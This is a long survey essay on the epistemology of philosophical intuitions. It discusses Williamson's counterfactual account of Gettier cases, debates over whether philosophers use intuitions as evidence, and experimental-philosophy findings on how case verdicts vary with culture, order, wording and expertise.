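Williamson's positive account depends on how he reconstructs Gettier's reasoning. Let G(x, p) mean that a person x stands to a proposition p in the way Gettier's story describes. Let J(x, p) mean that x has a justified true belief in p, and K(x, p) that x knows p. The symbol ◊ means "possibly", and A □→ B means "if A had been the case, B would have been the case". The argument is then:

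1. ◊∃x∃p G(x, p). Someone could be in the position the story describes.
2. ∃x∃p G(x, p) □→ ∀x∀p (G(x, p) → (J(x, p) & ¬K(x, p))). If someone had been, then anyone in that position would have had a justified true belief without knowledge.
3. So ◊∃x∃p (J(x, p) & ¬K(x, p)). There could be a justified true belief that is not knowledge.

On the standard account, a counterfactual such as premise 2 is true if its second half is true in the closest situations where its first half is true, meaning those most like the actual world. Premise 1 guarantees that someone could be in Smith's position. By premise 2, everyone in that position in the closest such situations has a justified true belief without knowledge. So justified true belief without knowledge is possible, which the theory rules out.

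Williamson does not use the stronger premise that, necessarily, anyone in Smith's position lacks knowledge but has a justified true belief, because the story is too short to support it. Gettier doesn't say that Smith has no strange background belief that would destroy his justification, and nobody could list everything that would have to be absent. Williamson also rejects the premise that, for each person, if that person had been in Smith's position, he or she would have had a justified true belief without knowledge. *Intuitions as Garden-Variety Counterfactual Judgments* (2007), a handout from a Harvard course, gives his reason. "If an animal had escaped from the zoo, it would have been a monkey" can be true, perhaps because the monkey house has a weak lock. It does not follow that Fred the elephant would have been a monkey if he had escaped.

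People routinely evaluate counterfactuals, as when a climber says that a rock would have hit her if it had fallen five seconds later. Williamson therefore concludes that the Gettier argument needs no special faculty of intuition. He extends this to possibility and necessity by noting that A is necessary if and only if a contradiction would have been true had A been false. On this account, people can use the same everyday ability to judge that Smith's situation is possible.

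The handout raises a good objection. If someone doubts that we know anything about God, our general skill with counterfactuals will not reassure them that we know what God would have done. Similarly, that skill does not show that people apply "know" correctly in strange cases. Gettier could also have used a real person in Smith's position. The verdict on that person would involve no counterfactual and would be just as doubtful as the verdict on Smith. So Williamson may have explained how we can learn from cases that never happened, but not why anyone should trust our judgments about knowledge in cases so unlike those in which we learned the word "know".

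### When the story comes true in the wrong way

Another problem with Premise 2 is that its truth depends on what the actual world is like. Ichikawa (2009), in *Knowing the intuition and knowing the counterfactual*, describes someone who looks at a clock at 8:28 and believes, from its reading, that it is 8:28. The clock is broken, having stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier. Readers judge that this person has a justified true belief but does not know the time.

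Now suppose that someone really has done all this, but knew in advance that the clock had stopped exactly twenty-four hours before. That person could work out that it was 8:28, and so knew the time. Someone in the actual world then fits the story and has knowledge, so it is false that anyone who fits the story lacks knowledge. Premise 2 fails, and Williamson has to say that the argument was unsound. Yet it is hard to believe that this person's existence makes the justified-true-belief theory any safer.

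Williamson replies that we should admit the mistake and repair the story by adding that the person did not know about the clock. He compares the mistake to another harmless error. Someone says that every man in the room is wearing a tie, and I see a man without one, mistake him for Dave, and say "Dave isn't". If Dave is wearing a tie, I was wrong, even though there was a man without one. Ichikawa thinks the comparison fails. A student who judges that the person in the clock story does not know the time has said nothing about actual owners of broken clocks. If she hears about the stranger, she can properly answer that this was not the case she had in mind.

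Ichikawa adds that few people could *know* premise 2, since nobody has checked the world for such strangers. If a story is about John McEnroe at a particular Wimbledon final, we can be more confident that nobody fits it in the wrong way. Williamson's account therefore implies that the McEnroe story makes a much better argument than the clock story, but both seem to refute the theory equally well.

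Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis proposed that readers treat the text as fiction. A novelist need not say that the heroine has a heart, and readers of the clock story likewise assume that the person knows nothing odd about the clock. The premises of the argument are then that things could be as they are in the story, and that *necessarily*, if they are, someone has a justified true belief without knowledge.

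Williamson (2009), in *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg*, answers that readers do not fill in stories this thoroughly. Until someone asks, hardly anyone thinks about whether the person knew when the clock stopped. What readers would add can also depend on the order of the questions, since the same reader might agree that the person has no wristwatch or that the person has a stopped one, whichever is suggested first. And if each reader's own additions fixed the case, two readers who gave opposite verdicts might be judging different cases, and a reader could refuse correction by saying that this is how she imagines it. Williamson prefers to let the public text fix the case and to accept some easily corrected errors, as scientists do.

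The blog post *counterfactuals and intuitions* (2005) gives a simpler repair, which its writer had suggested to Williamson after a talk. It puts "possibly" in front of the whole of premise 2, so the counterfactual need only be true in some possible world, not necessarily ours. The stranger with the clock is then no longer a counterexample. But given premise 1, the new premise is equivalent to saying that the story could come true in such a way that everyone in it has a justified true belief without knowledge. If the counterfactual holds in some world, then the story comes true in that way in the nearest world where it comes true at all. Conversely, the counterfactual holds in any world where the story comes true in that way. The new premise is therefore almost the same as the conclusion, and the counterfactual is unnecessary. This repaired argument is probably all that Gettier needed, but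 it lacks the link Williamson wanted to everyday reasoning about rocks and zoos.

### Looking for intuitions in famous cases

In *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012), Herman Cappelen asked whether philosophers actually use intuitions as evidence. He took three marks of an intuition from the writings of those who say that they do: it has a special feel, it counts as evidence without needing support and resists revision, and it comes from competence with concepts alone. He read a series of famous papers closely and reported that the judgments in them lacked these marks.

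One of the papers Cappelen examines is Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. Thomson asks you to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. She expects you to find it outrageous to claim that you must stay connected. On Cappelen's reading, she concludes at that point only that something is wrong with the argument that a right to life always takes priority, and she uses many further arguments to establish what the mistake is.

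Cappelen, in *X-Phi without Intuitions?*, adds Stewart Cohen's airport case. Mary and John want to know whether a flight stops in Chicago, where they have a vital meeting. A passenger looks at his itinerary and says he knows that it does. Mary and John worry about misprints, agree that he doesn't really know, and go to ask the airline. Cohen reaches his verdict by asking whose standard for knowledge is correct and weighing several answers. If the passenger's lower standard is correct, Mary and John should be able to say that he knows about the stop but that they had better check anyway. Cohen finds this hard to make sense of, and counts it against that answer. Cappelen points out that Cohen thought about the case for years, so his judgment was neither quick nor without reasons.

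Cohen's text supports Cappelen's claim that philosophers don't just read a story and have a flash of insight, since Cohen gives reasons for his verdict on the case. But one of those reasons, his objection to the lower standard, begins with the words "To my ear". It is a judgment about what sounds wrong, and he gives little further support for it in that passage. Jennifer Nagel, who works on the psychology of knowledge judgments, also allows that readers may need slow thought to follow a story while the step from the story to "she knows" remains quick and automatic. This is compatible with Cappelen's evidence that a philosopher spent years on a case.

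The marks Cappelen looked for are also more demanding than many defenders of intuition require. Ned Block argued that the citizens of China would not have a mind if they organised themselves to work like a brain, and he took the opposite conclusion to be absurd. But he said that the absurdity counted only if nobody could explain it away and there was no independent reason to accept the conclusion. His judgment lacks one of the marks, resistance to revision, yet he clearly used it against a theory.

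### Whether philosophers argue for their verdicts

Max Deutsch holds in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015) that philosophers argue for their verdicts on cases, so it hardly matters whether the verdicts are also intuitive. For example, Gettier points out whose coins make the statement true, and Deutsch takes this as an argument that Smith does not know it.

Kripke's best-known case suits this reading well. In it, a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness theorem and Gödel stole the manuscript. Kripke says that people whose only belief about Gödel is that he proved the theorem would still refer to Gödel, not Schmidt, when they use the name "Gödel". He supports this with real examples. Many people know of Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms about numbers. Dedekind discovered those axioms earlier, but these people are not talking about Dedekind when they say "Peano".

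Gettier himself writes that it is "equally clear" that Smith does not know, and gives the reason about the coins in only one sentence. To turn that reason into an argument, we need a general principle, perhaps that nobody knows a truth if their belief rests on something other than what makes it true. But a forecaster can know from today's pressure charts that it will rain tomorrow, even though tomorrow's rain is what makes that true. We could restrict the principle so that it doesn't apply to the forecaster, but the obvious way to choose the restriction is to ask which people seem to have knowledge. Gettier's sentence reads better as an explanation, for readers who already agree that Smith lacks knowledge, of why he lacks it.

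Landes (2020), in *Philosophy and Philosophy*, concludes that Gettier's argument, if he gives one, is bad. This is a problem for Deutsch and Cappelen, whose readings were supposed to protect philosophy from doubts about intuitions. If philosophers gave up the justified-true-belief theory because of Gettier's argument, and the argument is bad, then they gave it up for bad reasons.

Landes also questions the method of reading the original papers closely. Readers do not accept Gettier's conclusion on his word, because philosophers disagree too much for one philosopher's word to settle anything. Landes thinks that a philosopher who presents a case is like someone pointing at a thing for others to see. The readers' justification then depends on what they work out for themselves, and may have little to do with the author's reasons. Deutsch could reply that readers can work out good arguments too,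 and later writers have supplied some, for example by comparing Smith with people who guess correctly, but then we need to study readers as well as texts.

Any argument for a verdict also has premises, and a critic can ask why we should believe them. Deutsch answers that this regress affects every subject and gives no special reason to appeal to intuitions. That is true, but a chemist can repeat a measurement when a premise is challenged. In philosophy, the last premise is often another verdict, such as the one about the forecaster.

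### Evidence in ethics

Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, defends the most sweeping version of the denial that philosophers use intuitions as evidence. He rejects what he calls descriptive evidentialism, the claim that philosophers treat the fact that P is intuitive as evidence for P. He accepts that they use premises that happen to be intuitive, but suggests that saying so is like saying that they use premises formulated by carbon-based life forms, which is true but irrelevant.

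Herok also does not deny that an intuition can be evidence for something else. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, and asked whether you would plug in for life. Most people's first impulse is to refuse, which is evidence against the psychological theory that people care only about pleasure. Herok rejects the usual further claim that Nozick offers this impulse as evidence that people *should not* plug in, and so against the ethical theory that only pleasure matters.

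Nevin Climenhaga, who defends the view that philosophers rely on intuitions, suggests a test from probability theory. E is evidence for T, given background knowledge K, if P(T | E & K) is greater than P(T | K). Someone uses E as evidence for T if they are more confident in T given E and K than given K alone. Herok objects that philosophical papers seldom report their writers' confidence, and that some philosophers publish arguments that do not persuade them. William Lycan wrote that he would not bet ten dollars on a doctrine he would "kill and die for" in print. Herok therefore counts only the reasons a philosopher offers publicly.

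This standard makes Herok's claim much easier to defend. A chemist who reports that a solution turned blue relied on her eyes, even if she doesn't add "it looked blue to me". Similarly, a philosopher who writes only "it would be wrong to push him" may have no basis for saying so except that it seems wrong, and readers may have no other basis for agreeing. Herok is probably right that ethicists rarely cite their own states of mind as reasons, but it doesn't follow that their arguments would survive if those states turned out to be unreliable.

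Herok's doctoral thesis, *Biting the bullet* (2023), adds an argument from how often ethicists reach conclusions that almost nobody finds intuitive. Michael Tooley defended infanticide, David Benatar argued that coming into existence is always a harm, and John Taurek denied that we should save five people rather than one merely because five is more. Herok asks why these philosophers would dismiss intuitions so readily if intuitions were evidence. He considers eight ways of reconciling the dismissals with a reliance on intuition, such as weighing intuitions against each other or against a theory's virtues, and concludes that none fits what Tooley, Benatar and Taurek wrote.

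Benatar's argument is a doubtful example for this purpose. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. One of his reasons is that this would explain judgments most people share, such as that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. So he rejects one very common judgment partly because of others. Even if he relies on *what* people judge and not on the fact *that* they judge it, as Herok can insist, his argument is only as good as those judgments.

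### What else appeals to intuition could be for

Philosophers say that a theory "has counterintuitive consequences" or "respects our intuitions", and they count this against the theory or in its favor. They also build discussions around dilemmas in which each side seems true. If they do not use intuitions as evidence, they need some other reason to do this.

James Andow offers those who deny that intuitions are evidence an explanation of why philosophers appeal to familiar cases and existing beliefs. He imagines people who share their thoughts about philosophical questions but never try to justify a claim or change each other's minds. To make the others understand an unfamiliar idea, one of them would still have to start from familiar cases and things they already believed, say which assumptions she was holding fixed, and show how her idea fitted or clashed with the rest of their views. So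 each of these habits could help people understand one another even where nobody was offering evidence. Andow claims only that this explanation is satisfactory, not that it is the best one.

His explanation works well for the examples at the start of a lecture, but less well when philosophers choose between theories. If a speaker used the Smith story only to make an idea clear and a listener replied that Smith does know, the speaker could pick a different example. When a philosopher uses the story to refute the justified-true-belief theory, the philosopher has to answer that reply because it threatens the refutation. The verdict on Smith is therefore a premise in that debate, though this does not settle whether the premise rests on an intuition.

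### Knowledge as part of nature

Hilary Kornblith agrees with Williamson that philosophers should study knowledge itself and not our concept of it, but he gives judgments about cases a much smaller role. He compares a philosopher to a rock collector who gathers samples of an interesting kind of stone. At first she can only go by what looks similar. As she learns what the samples have in common, she may throw out some that looked perfect and add others that looked wrong. Maynes (2021), in *The Method(s) of Cases*, attributes to both Kornblith and Michael Devitt the view that intuitions help to identify the subject and then give way to better empirical methods.

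Kornblith looks for those methods partly in the study of animals. Behavioural biologists explain how a bird protects its nest or recovers hidden food by saying what it knows about predators and places. Their explanations need a category of true beliefs that come from reliable processes, because such beliefs help animals to survive. Kornblith takes knowledge to be that category. On his approach, the verdict on Smith is a sample that a good theory could give us reason to discard, as the collector discards fool's gold.

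Kornblith thus treats knowledge as a natural kind like lead, not like bachelorhood. But if a collector's samples turn out to be two kinds of stone, she has to decide which kind she was collecting. Similarly, if biologists find one category that includes Smith's belief and another that excludes it, we can decide which to call knowledge only by judging who has knowledge. Goldman therefore gives intuitions a continuing role in inquiry, not just at the start. Kornblith's model is also hard to extend to ethics, because it is unclear which science would study rightness once our first judgments had picked it out.

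### Variation under another name

Experimental philosophers use surveys to test whether judgments about cases vary with things that should not matter, such as a person's culture or the order in which the cases are presented. Cappelen argues that if philosophers never rely on intuitions, these researchers are criticizing a practice that does not exist. The researchers answer that they can do without the word "intuition", since most of their surveys ask only whether a claim about a case is true. Edouard Machery, a leading critic of arguments from cases, defines his target without the word. As Maynes explains, Machery's criticism requires only that philosophers treat people's responses to cases, whatever kind of mental state these are, as evidence that those responses are correct.

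Cappelen thinks this makes the target too broad. A girl called Nora bites into a strawberry ice cream and says "This is delicious!" Cappelen judges that what she says is true outright, not just relative to her tastes, and he has co-written a book defending that view. It would not trouble him to learn that 8.2 per cent more students agree with him in Hong Kong than in New Jersey, because the students have not considered his reasons. A critic who wants to challenge his judgment has to engage with those reasons.

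This is convincing about Nora, whose case depends on a technical theory of truth, but much less convincing about Smith, because Gettier expected readers to agree without any theory. Where philosophers do give reasons, researchers can test them. A survey could ask whether it sounds wrong to say that someone knows where a flight stops but that we need to check further. If the answers depended on the speaker's first language, Cohen's argument would be in doubt, even though he thought about it for years.

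Williamson's account does not protect against such findings either. He accepts that experiments could in principle undermine the methods of any intellectual community by showing that its members' judgments vary too much to be even moderately reliable. But he denies that philosophers must stop work until someone has tested their judgments, and he objects to using beginning students' answers to discredit trained philosophers. If good evidence showed that the order of the stories swayed trained readers' verdicts on Smith, many of those readers would not know that Smith lacks knowledge, and on Williamson's theory they would have lost their evidence.

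## Whether case judgments vary with culture, wording and expertise

Frank Jackson accepts that what people find intuitive about a case is a factual question, but he thinks philosophers can usually answer it by consulting their own intuitions or polling their students. Experimental philosophers consider this too casual. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, recommend precautions against students copying one another's answers or giving the answer they think the lecturer wants. Researchers usually give each participant a vignette, a short story based on a philosophical case, and ask for a private verdict. They compare the answers of different groups statistically.

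### The argument from variation

Suppose that most readers from one country said that Smith has knowledge, and most readers from another said that he doesn't. Where a reader grew up makes no difference to what Smith knows, so many of these readers must be wrong. The argument from variation generalises this:

1. People's verdicts on philosophical cases vary with some factor, such as their culture or the story they read just before.
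2. That factor has no bearing on whether the verdicts are true.
3. So the verdicts are not a reliable guide to the truth.
4. So philosophers should not use them as evidence for theories, unless they can show that their own verdicts escape the problem.

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, gave an early version of the argument from variation, aimed at philosophers who hope to learn how people ought to form beliefs by systematising intuitions. Stich had earlier imagined people who reason very differently from us and whose intuitions approve of their way of reasoning. Philosophers in both groups could systematise their intuitions and arrive at different rules, and neither could say why their own intuitions should count for more. Critics objected that such people were fictional, so Weinberg and colleagues looked for real examples. A philosopher could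 still reply that each group has its own correct rules. Weinberg and colleagues call this preposterous, because given their results it would mean different standards of good belief for rich and poor.

Edouard Machery extended the argument in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) and concluded that philosophers should suspend judgment about most of the cases they argue from. He thinks people are prone to misjudge such cases because the cases separate features that normally go together, as Gettier's case separates well-supported true belief from knowledge. Someone who can tell who knows what in daily life may be much worse at judging these cases. He also thinks it is dogmatic to insist on one's own verdict when equally competent people disagree and one cannot show that they are worse judges of the case.

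The argument is weaker against philosophers who, like Goldman, use verdicts as evidence about people's concepts. As Stich and Tobia explain, people from two cultures who judge a case differently may simply have different concepts. Order effects are a problem even for Goldman, because the order in which people read the cases doesn't change their concept of knowledge.

### Gettier cases across cultures

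Weinberg and colleagues had reasons to expect cultural differences. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his collaborators had found that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. Jonathan Haidt's group had asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts that were disgusting but harmed nobody. Judgments about whether such acts were wrong usually differed more between richer and poorer people than between Brazilians and Americans of the same class.

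The 2001 team surveyed students at Rutgers University. In their Gettier case, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He does not know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students chose whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car. Bob's belief closely resembles ordinary knowledge, but he formed it because of a different car from the one that makes it true. The team therefore expected East Asian students to be more willing to say that he knows.

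The other stories included these:

- A falling rock hits Charles and rewires his brain, so that he always estimates the temperature correctly. He is unaware of the change.
- Mike sees a zebra at the zoo, but he could not have told it from a cleverly painted mule.
- Jim believes that nicotine without smoke does not cause cancer. The tobacco companies could have faked his evidence, though they didn't.

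The table gives the share of each group that chose "really knows".

| Story | Western students | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Jill's car | 17 of 66 (26%) | East Asian: 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Jill's car | 17 of 66 (26%) | Indian subcontinent: 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Charles and the rock | 61 of 189 (32%) | East Asian: 3 of 25 (12%) |
| The zebra | 19 of 62 (31%) | Indian subcontinent: 12 of 24 (50%) |
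| Nicotine | 7 of 66 (11%) | Indian subcontinent: 7 of 23 (30%) |

The differences in the table are large, but each comparison group had only about two dozen students. Of the 23 East Asian students sampled at Rutgers, 13 chose "really knows", but the true figure for East Asian students there could easily have been below 40% or above 70%. The statistical evidence for some differences was also weak. For the zebra story, the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance when there is really none (the p-value) was 0.0499, just below the 0.05 threshold that researchers commonly use for significance.

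The team also tested two other versions of Charles's story. In one, scientists sent by the elders of his community rewire his brain, and in the other, a meteor changes the brains of everybody on an island. The difference between Western and East Asian students was not statistically significant in either version, which the team took as a sign that East Asians give more weight to the community. But only 20 East Asian students judged the elders story and only 10 Western students judged the island story, so the team could easily have missed a real difference.

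Later researchers mostly failed to find these differences. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of repeat studies, records that Kim and Yuan found no cultural difference on Jill's car in 2015. Hamid Seyedsayamdost published surveys of four more groups of participants that year, two online and two in person. Knobe's *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021) says that these and other studies overturned the early claims about the Gettier, temperature, zebra and nicotine cases.

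Stich himself helped produce some of the contrary evidence. He joined a team led by Machery that surveyed people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017), the team reported that people in all four countries denied knowledge in some cases of justified true belief, and suggested that a core of everyday thinking about knowledge may be innate and universal.

So cultural comparisons of Gettier judgments now give very little support to the argument from variation. The newer results favor Goldman's view, which requires people's concepts to be largely alike. But findings of no difference can also fail to replicate. Hall and colleagues repeated a 2015 study of Gettier cases and confirmed several of its claims, but they found a difference in judgments about knowledge where the original study had found none (discussed in Schmidt 2024).

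### Names across cultures

Cultural differences in judgments about Kripke's story of Gödel and Schmidt have held up better. In 2004, Machery and colleagues gave students in the United States and Hong Kong a version in which John has heard only that Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem. In fact Schmidt proved it and Gödel claimed the credit. The students had to say whether John, when he says "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the theorem or the person who claimed credit for it.

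The first answer fits descriptivism, the theory that a name refers to whoever satisfies the description the speaker associates with it. The second fits Kripke's view that the name refers to the man who was called Gödel, because John's use of it goes back to him through other speakers. Nearly all philosophers give the second answer. In the 2004 study the Western students were divided, while a strong majority of the Asian students gave the first.

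Noah van Dongen and colleagues later combined the studies on this question, and Knobe reanalysed their data. On the Gödel story, a little more than half of Western participants and a little less than half of Asian participants agreed with Kripke. When Knobe pooled the answers to all the stories about names, including this one, the figures were 56% and 45%. Some of the other stories showed a smaller difference in the same direction, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

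This is a real cultural difference, but disagreement within each culture is much larger. If the question has a single right answer, at most 56% of the Western answers were correct. That is a bigger problem for philosophers who rely on such verdicts than the eleven-point gap between cultures. Stich and Tobia make a similar point about most of the studies they survey, and add that some disagreement may come from participants who misread the story or weren't paying attention.

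The question itself may also mislead people. "Who is John talking about?" could mean the person John has in mind or the person the name stands for, and people's answers could depend on which meaning they choose. Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot avoided the question by getting participants to use such names themselves, and found that their use fitted Kripke's view. Ryle would have expected something like this, since he thought people could use words skilfully without being good at describing how they do it. The result suggests that, for theories of reference, how people use names is better evidence than what they say when asked about reference.

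### The order of the stories

Keith Lehrer imagined a Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer and computer in his head. The device gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, which he accepts without checking them or knowing where they come from. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer found it clear that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, and used the case against reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process.

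In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that Truetemp knows. Some had just read about a clear case of knowledge, some about a clear lack of knowledge, and some had read no other story. People agreed more after reading about a clear lack of knowledge and less after reading about clear knowledge, as if judging Truetemp by contrast. Philosophers cited this result for years as evidence that intuitions are unstable.

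The statistical evidence was weak. Knobe notes that the p-value for the overall effect was 0.048, and that the p-values for the two comparisons with people who had read no other story were 0.043 and 0.054. Adrian Ziółkowski repeated the experiment three times, once in Polish, and found no significant effect. Ziółkowski and colleagues then repeated it with 1,626 people, and the average ratings were almost identical in all three conditions. But people still disagreed a great deal about Truetemp. Many chose the middle of the scale, and others were sure that he knows or that he doesn't.

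The 2008 experiment required some stories that most people would find clear. If nobody could reliably recognise a plain case of knowledge, the experiment could not have contrasted Truetemp with one. *A Defense of Intuitions* (2008) uses a related argument to limit the sceptical conclusion, holding that the experimentalists' own studies suggest that some intuitions are reliable.

Judgments about moral cases do show some order effects. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it onto another track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. People tend to judge pulling the switch more harshly if they have just considered pushing the man. Knobe accepts that these effects are real but says they arise only with certain kinds of cases.

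An order effect gives a minimum for how many verdicts are wrong. Suppose that 70% of people approve of pulling the switch when they read that story first, and 60% approve when they read it second. Then at least 10% of people would change their verdict with the order. Each of them is wrong in one of the two orders, so across both orders at least 5% of verdicts are wrong. The true figure could be larger, since some people may change their verdict in the opposite direction, which would hide some of the changes. But with these figures, most verdicts could still be correct. To show that verdicts on a case are worthless, a critic would need a very large order effect, or a further reason to doubt people whose verdicts stay the same.

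### Surroundings and wording

Psychologists also reported that a bad smell, a bitter drink or a chance to wash one's hands could change moral judgments. Later research has failed to support most of these results. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 51 studies, with 5,102 participants, on whether disgust from an unrelated source makes people judge more harshly. The average effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. A 2011 study with 57 participants found that a bitter drink made moral judgments much harsher, but Ghelfi and colleagues did not find this effect when they repeated the study with 1,137 participants.

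Changing the story itself has more dependable effects than changing the surroundings. A team led by Florian Cova tried to replicate 40 experiments in experimental philosophy and succeeded with about 70%. Knobe gives a success rate of 90% for studies that changed the text of the story or question. Almost none of the studies that changed only the surroundings have replicated successfully.

The high rate for changes to the text doesn't mean that irrelevant details easily sway readers, because researchers often change the text in ways that matter, as when they turn a lucky belief into an ordinary one. But Stich and Tobia do report effects of font, which is clearly irrelevant, on judgments about knowledge. They also describe a study in which philosophers whose first language was English judged cases about knowledge differently from those whose first language was Dutch, German or Swedish, although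 all read the stories in English. If this finding holds up, it will be harder to dismiss than an effect of disgust, because the participants were philosophers and language is part of how anyone understands a story.

Wording also affected people's judgments in an experiment on free will. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything that happens. Most participants who were asked a general question said that nobody in that universe could be fully morally responsible for anything. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in that universe and kills his wife and children, and most of them said that he is fully responsible.

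These answers contradict each other, since Bill cannot be responsible if nobody is. Sytsma and colleagues call this a framing effect. Knobe calls it inconsistency rather than instability, because the two groups answered different questions, and people might give the same pair of answers on any day and in any country. Philosophers have long known that convictions about principles can conflict with convictions about cases. The conflict means at least one of the two common verdicts is false, but it doesn't support the idea that verdicts shift with irrelevant features of the situation.

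### Whether philosophers judge better

Williamson objected to using beginners' answers to discredit trained philosophers. His objection is a form of the expertise defence. Its proponents argue that nobody tests the methods of mathematics by asking the public for its mathematical intuitions, so philosophy should not be judged by surveys of people who have never studied it.

Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot (2022), in *Philosophers' linguistic expertise*, distinguish several claims that this defence treats as one. Philosophers might judge cases better because they have practised with imaginary cases and know which details matter. They might know more about the subject, as a moral philosopher knows more about ethics. Or they might be better at interpreting a story, by adding what the context supplies and ignoring associations that don't apply. If philosophers have any of these advantages, surveys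 of the public might be weak evidence about philosophers' verdicts.

Researchers have tested the defence mainly in ethics. Fischer and colleagues count eight studies that directly compared the stability of philosophers' and other people's verdicts. All eight concerned ethically relevant questions, and all found that irrelevant factors influenced the philosophers. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave trolley problems and similar cases to professional philosophers, including specialists in ethics. The order of the cases influenced the specialists as much as it did other people. Asking them to reflect first made no difference, and neither did self-reported expertise on the issue. According to Stich and Tobia, in some of the comparisons order changed philosophers' verdicts but not those of non-philosophers.

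This is strong evidence against the defence for trolley problems, because philosophers know these cases well and had probably formed opinions about them before the experiment. There is less evidence in other areas. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found that the verdicts of specialists in the theory of knowledge only partly matched textbook verdicts. Samuel Schindler and Pierre Saint-Germier compared philosophers with other people on six cases from outside ethics, and the philosophers' verdicts were closer to the textbook ones on three. Neither result shows who judges more accurately, since textbook verdicts come from earlier philosophers. Philosophers have no measure of success for verdicts about knowledge comparable to the recovery of a surgeon's patients.

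Philosophers' agreement could also come from training or selection. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that teachers train students to share their intuitions, or that students who find the standard verdicts strange give up philosophy. Either process would make philosophers agree more than the public does, even if the standard verdicts were false.

Fischer and colleagues tested people's ability to interpret stories. When people read a word, they automatically recall facts about the typical thing it stands for. "Zombie" brings to mind rotting bodies that eat people. Philosophers also use the word for an imaginary creature that looks and behaves exactly like a human but has no conscious experience, so readers of a philosophical story about zombies must ignore the rotting bodies. Readers who don't fully ignore the more familiar meaning show what the researchers call a linguistic salience bias.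 The researchers asked academic philosophers and psychology undergraduates to rate how plausible simple sentences were. The philosophers were better at using concepts, but the bias influenced both groups to a similar extent and in similar places.

So philosophers seem to have a real skill, but it doesn't protect them from at least one error that it ought to prevent. The same research suggests a modest remedy, which is to write the stories more carefully. John Turri found that laypeople's verdicts moved closer to those in philosophy textbooks when a story made the relevant facts easier to notice. A reader may think that Smith knows because she hasn't noticed whose coins matter. If a clearer story changes her mind, her first verdict was hardly evidence about knowledge.

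### Agreement across groups

Knobe collected much of the evidence from re-tests in his 2021 review. He had expected experiments to reveal many cultural and situational differences, and changed his mind when they didn't. In a study by Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues, 5,268 people in many countries judged whether someone in a universe where everything is determined could have free will. About half said yes, with no significant difference between regions of the world. Toni Adleberg and colleagues examined fourteen cases in which others had suspected that men and women judge differently, and found a difference in only one, about a brain in a vat.

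Knobe grants that some philosophical judgments are related to personality and ways of thinking. Hannikainen's team gave some participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Of those with the lowest score, 42% said that free will is impossible in a determined universe, compared with 63% of those with the highest. More reflective people are also more likely to agree with philosophers about Gettier cases. If careful thinkers are better judges, such a correlation is a reason to prefer their verdicts, but it may only show that careful thinkers resemble philosophers.

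Jonathan Weinberg later pointed out a weakness in Knobe's claim that intuitions are stable. If half of the participants in every country say yes and half say no, something must explain why one person says yes and another no. Verdicts vary with that factor, even though researchers haven't identified it. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, accepts the objection, says that his earlier account of stability was wrong, and offers a different explanation of the divided answers.

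### Conflict within one person

Suppose a town responds to loud parties by forbidding people to make music at home after midnight if they live within fifty feet of anyone else. A woman comes home late and sings to herself almost inaudibly. Knobe reports that he felt at once that she broke the rule and also that she didn't. He proposes that most people have both intuitions about such cases, and that when a survey forces them to choose, some choose one and some the other.

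He cites several kinds of evidence for this. In a study of rules, Brian Flanagan and colleagues gave each participant four cases. In two, somebody violates the wording of a rule without defeating its purpose, and in the other two, somebody defeats the purpose without violating the wording. If people had fixed and opposing intuitions, some would always judge by the wording and others always by the purpose, but most participants judged by the wording in some cases and by the purpose in others.

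The same pattern appears in answers to an ancient puzzle about identity. Over many years, an owner replaces every plank of a ship, keeps the old planks, and then builds a second ship from them. Which ship is the original? David Rose and colleagues put a version of this question to 25 groups from 22 countries, and nearly all the groups were divided. In 13 groups, between 60% and 70% chose the repaired ship. Vilius Dranseika later let participants answer that it makes sense to call either ship the original, and most of them did.

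Knobe and Hannikainen presented more recent evidence in a talk on fifteen thought experiments. According to the abstract, which Bauer published in *Talk* (2026), they asked people how conflicted they felt and tracked their mouse movements as they chose an answer. Conflict was more common when the answer a person rejected was more popular with others. This is what one would expect if the popular answer attracts even people who reject it.

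Knobe describes the overall evidence as moderate, and limits his claim to questions on which philosophers have long disagreed. This excludes Gettier's case, since most philosophers agree that Smith lacks knowledge. Some people's intuitions may also differ because they know different things. John Protzko and colleagues found that people with less education were more inclined to think that a person's obligations stay with the body if two people swap brains. Knobe suggests that some participants may have known too little about what brains do.

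The hypothesis affects how we should interpret survey results. Suppose a philosopher believes one answer and learns that 79% of the public gives the other. If people have different intuitions, she has some reason to doubt her starting point. But if everybody is drawn to both answers, the public shares her starting point and has reached a different conclusion after a few seconds' thought, so she has much less reason to care about it.

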